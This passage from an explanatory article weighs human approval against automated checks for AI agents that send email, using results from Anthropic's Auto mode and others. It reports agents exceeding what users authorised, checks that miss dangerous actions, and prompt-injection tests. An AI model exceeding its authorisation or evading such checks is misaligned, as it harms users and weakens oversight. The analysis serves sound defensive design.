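| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check caught 89%. The most important result for anyone who plans to have a person review whatever the check lets through is that the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%.

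The testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's results stayed about the same. The testers' decline is consistent with people getting used to clicking "approve".

Anthropic published these results to justify making Auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had nothing of their own to lose. Tom would probably take more care over an email to his own supplier, and an email is easier to read than a shell command. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while an email to the wrong Anna looks normal. We can't tell from this experiment whether Tom would catch far more than 13.6% of bad emails or even fewer.

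Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among coding sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own modes, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

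### What automated checks miss

Auto mode uses a second language model to decide whether to block an action before it runs. As Anthropic described it in March, the model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If this flags the action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

The second pass is meant to reduce false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But the second pass also let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both passes could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

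The published miss rates vary enormously with the test. All of these are for Claude Code, and some are for different versions of the check:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the check | 7% |
| The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
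| 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration scenarios | 81% |

The 81% comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, an article about an outside test. The test used deliberately ambiguous cases, so 81% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. The result suggests the check is much weaker when the danger depends on what the user meant.

Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a developer who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the project's history. Similarly, "sort it out with Anna" doesn't authorise an agent to offer her a discount by email, but a check could easily treat it as permission.

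The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned. Like withholding the inbox from a judge model, this keeps hostile emails out, and it also keeps the agent's arguments from influencing the decision. But without the tool results, the check can't determine whether the agent found a value in a search or made it up.

Such a check would receive Tom's request to "send Anna the third-quarter figures" and a call addressed to an Anna, but not the search result that listed two Annas. In a very similar example that Anthropic says the check should block, a user says "cancel my job", and the agent picks the job with the closest name and tries to delete it. A check that applied the same standard to email might stop the message to Anna Kovacs, but that standard would equally justify stopping a correct one to Anna Keller.

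Results on prompt injection look better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in Auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks off, so the checks had very few attacks left to stop. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of the value of automated review. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

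### What the reviewer needs to see

When Barlow had ChatGPT send an email, it described what it was about to do and let him allow or deny it. He had to click "Details" to read the exact email, so a user in a hurry could approve a message without seeing its text.

For the email to the wrong Anna, a better approval screen might look like this:

```
From       tom@example.com (your own mailbox)
To         Anna Kovacs <kovacs@supplier.example>
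           OUTSIDE YOUR COMPANY. You last wrote to her 3 days ago.
           You typed "Anna". The agent found this address in a search.
           Also matches: Anna Keller, Finance
Reaches    1 mailbox
Attached   q3_figures_final.xlsx   Sheets: Summary, Salaries
           You have never sent this file outside the company.
Text       Hi Anna, the Q3 figures are attached. Best, Tom
```

Tom couldn't spot the mistake from the text itself, because it would read the same if it were going to the right person. The lines that help him show where the address came from and the other match, so he doesn't have to remember that he knows two people called Anna.

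The approval screen should show how many people an email will reach, so a mailing list appears as "Reaches 200 mailboxes". Addresses the user has never written to should come first, since an unfamiliar address is easy to overlook when it is 14th in the list. The From line matters for anyone who uses shared mailboxes, and OpenAI advises users of its Outlook app to confirm both the mailbox and the recipients before approving.

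Ordinary code should produce every line of the approval request except the text of the email. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its automated check because a persuasive one could mislead the check, just as it could mislead a person. If the agent adds "Anna asked for this yesterday", Tom may approve the email without looking, even if the agent got that claim from a forged email.

Warnings should also be rare. If Tom works in sales, nearly all his emails go outside the company, and he will soon stop noticing a red "external" label on each one. A warning that says "You have never sent this file outside the company" would appear much less often.

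### Objections to holding every email

The most obvious objection is delay. A customer locked out of an account on Saturday can't wait until Tom gets back on Monday. The agent can immediately send a fixed acknowledgement without his approval, giving the phone number of someone on duty, while the real answer waits for review. But if the customer needs the answer itself within minutes, the company should either have someone available to approve messages or accept the risk of sending without review.

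Reviewing emails also takes time. If an agent writes 200 emails a day and Tom needs 30 seconds to review each, he spends 100 minutes a day on them, which may be more time than the agent saves him. If 150 of them are receipts and acknowledgements that he doesn't need to read, reviewing the other 50 takes 25 minutes.

Those who favour Auto mode argue that people would often approve emails by reflex, without really reading them. The experiment supports them, at least for code. But its results are better evidence against asking 50 times in a session than against asking at all. Each receipt Tom has to approve leaves him less attention for the contract further down the queue, so he might catch more errors if he were asked less often.

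An agent that keeps stopping to ask is also less useful, and people respond by turning the questions off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed the permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all the prompts bypassed. If Tom would switch off a strict rule in the second week, a looser one that he keeps on would protect Anna better.

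There is some evidence that the interruptions reduce how much work gets done. At companies that had adopted Auto mode, people who used it completed about 25% more code changes than those who didn't. Heavy users may have been quicker to adopt it, so the mode may not have caused the whole difference. Interruptions are easier to avoid with email than with code, because the agent can often carry on without an answer. It can write ten separate emails in the morning and leave them for Tom to read in one sitting.

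### When is a review worth its cost?

The objections all concern cost, and whether the cost is worth paying depends on the email. Four quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the message is wrong
- r, the share of wrong messages that a reviewer catches
- L, the average loss if a wrong message goes out
- c, the cost of one review, including the reviewer's time and any harm from the delay

Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the company pays c, and the errors that the reviewer misses still cost p × (1 − r) × L. The review is worthwhile if the second total is lower:

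c + p(1 − r)L < pL

which simplifies to:

p × r × L > c

With invented numbers, a contract email and a receipt give very different results:

| | Contract email | Receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance it is wrong (p) | 1% | 0.01% |
| Share of errors caught (r) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss if wrong (L) | $2,000 | $20 |
| Value of a review (p × r × L) | $12 | $0.0012 |
| Cost of a review (c) | $1 | $1 |

Reviewing the contract email saves $12 for every dollar it costs. Reviewing the receipt saves about a tenth of a cent, which is less than the cost of even a two-second glance. Review would be worthwhile if more than about one in 1,200 contract emails went wrong, but for receipts the error rate would have to exceed one in 12.

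#### How good is the reviewer?

An r of 0.6 is high compared with the coding experiment. If Tom caught 17% of errors, as the testers did early in a session, reviewing the contract email would be worth $3.40. If he caught 5%, as they did after 50 prompts, it would be worth exactly the $1 it costs. So if Tom has just clicked through 50 receipts, there may be no point in showing him the contract.

An automated check that runs first reduces the value of a human review further, because fewer errors remain and those may be harder to spot. Suppose the check missed 11% of wrong contract emails, and Tom caught 5% of what was left, as in the experiment:

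0.01 × 0.11 × 0.05 × $2,000 ≈ $0.11

On these numbers, nobody should review even the contract. This is the strongest quantitative argument for Auto mode, but it applies results about dangerous shell commands to email. Tom knows things the software doesn't, such as which Anna he meant and what he has agreed to over the phone, so his errors should overlap with the software's less than the testers' did. Until someone measures that overlap for email, a company shouldn't use figures about shell commands to justify dropping the review of contracts.

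A company can measure its own r by repeating the experiment. The approval screen occasionally shows a message with a planted mistake, such as the wrong recipient, and the software records whether the reviewer approves it. The release component must never send the planted message. If reviewers catch only two of 20, the company needs a better screen or a shorter queue.

#### What is easy to leave out of the loss

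People who estimate L tend to think of a typical mistake, but rare ones can dominate the average. Suppose 99% of wrong receipts cost $20, while 1% attach the whole customer list and cost $500,000. The average loss is then:

0.99 × $20 + 0.01 × $500,000 ≈ $5,020

The value of reviewing one receipt rises from about a tenth of a cent to 30 cents, which is still below $1 but would justify a quick look at the attachment. A better remedy is to give the receipt tool no attachment field, so that the expensive mistake can't happen.

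People also often leave out harm to recipients. If Tom's agent discloses a job applicant's salary, the applicant bears much of the loss, and that loss counts even if Tom's company never pays for it. When the sender is content with the message, as ColonistOne's operator was, r for this kind of harm is close to zero, however carefully the sender reads the message.

The rule also treats each message as separate, which is wrong for a template. If a receipt template has the wrong refund terms, every receipt is wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such an error, a reviewer would catch 60% of them, and the company will send 10,000 receipts at a loss of $20 each:

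0.01 × 0.6 × 10,000 × $20 = $1,200

It makes sense to review the template once, with care, and then to leave the individual receipts alone.

### Which emails can go out automatically?

An email is a good candidate for automatic sending if p and L are both small and the company has reason to believe they are. In practice, that means meeting four conditions.

The text comes from a fixed template that a person has approved. Code fills in a few fields, such as an order number and a date, and rejects values in the wrong format. The model can choose the template but can't add a sentence, so it can't make a promise or paste in something from another email.

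An agent may send without asking only if the system already has the recipient on record for that kind of email. For a receipt, code takes the address from the order, so a first-time customer qualifies. An address that the model found in a search doesn't qualify, even if it belongs to a regular contact.

An agent may send an email without asking when the worst likely outcome is easy to put right. Nylas suggests allowing this for order confirmations, scheduling acknowledgements and routine status replies, but would keep a person involved in anything that commits the company to money, contracts or legal positions. Using a template doesn't make an email low-stakes, since "Your contract is terminated" could be a template too.

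Nylas proposes capping each mailbox at 50 messages an hour and 200 a day to start. Such a cap also limits the damage when messages follow a fixed template, but not when they are free text. For example, if a wrong receipt costs at most $20, 200 of them cost at most $4,000 in a day.

Applied to some common cases, the conditions give roughly these results:

| Email | Who writes the text | Source of the address | Release |
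|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Template | Order record | Automatic |
| "We have your message" | Template | The verified sender | Automatic, once per thread |
| Confirming a meeting Tom has accepted | Template | Calendar entry | Automatic |
| "Thanks, got it" to a colleague | Model | The message it answers | Automatic, if the agent has read only that thread |
| Answer to a customer's question about a refund | Model | Customer record | Review |
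| Third-quarter figures to Anna | Model | Mailbox search | Review |
| First email to a sales lead | Model | The web | Review, with a cap and an opt-out list |
| Contract or price offer | Model or Tom | Any | Review, however good the record |

The reply to a colleague is an exception to the rule about templates. If the agent has read only the thread and replies only to someone already in it, it can reveal little that person couldn't already see. It could still agree to something on Tom's behalf, so this exception suits people whose colleagues mostly send them routine updates.

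#### How much testing is enough?

Nylas advises running the agent in draft-only mode for at least 14 days, and keeping human approval if the agent would have sent even one wrong message in that time. The company using the agent should then compare what the agent would have sent with what a person would have approved, over at least 100 real messages. On the first day of real sending, Nylas would limit the agent to five emails an hour.

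These are sensible steps, but 100 messages are too few to establish a very low error rate. If an agent makes no mistakes in n independent messages, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 100 messages that is 3%, or 300 times the rate assumed for the receipt. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 messages without a mistake.

A company can put the 3% into the decision rule and solve for the loss it can accept:

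L < c / (p × r) = $1 / (0.03 × 0.6) ≈ $56

If a review costs $1 and catches 60% of errors, 100 error-free messages are enough to justify automatic sending when the average mistake costs less than about $56. A hundred would be enough for receipts but far too few for contracts. A fixed template avoids part of the problem because the company can inspect the code and wording directly instead of inferring their safety from a run of successes.

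Someone still has to check a sample of emails after the agent starts sending by itself. If Tom reads one automatic email in 50, he won't stop a particular mistake, but he can find out that p is higher than he thought. He also needs a switch that stops all sending but lets the agent keep reading mail. Nylas puts this switch outside the agent's process and checks it before every send, so the model can't bypass it.

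When an agent gets a new model, template or mail tool, it should go back to only writing drafts for a while, because its clean record was for the old version.
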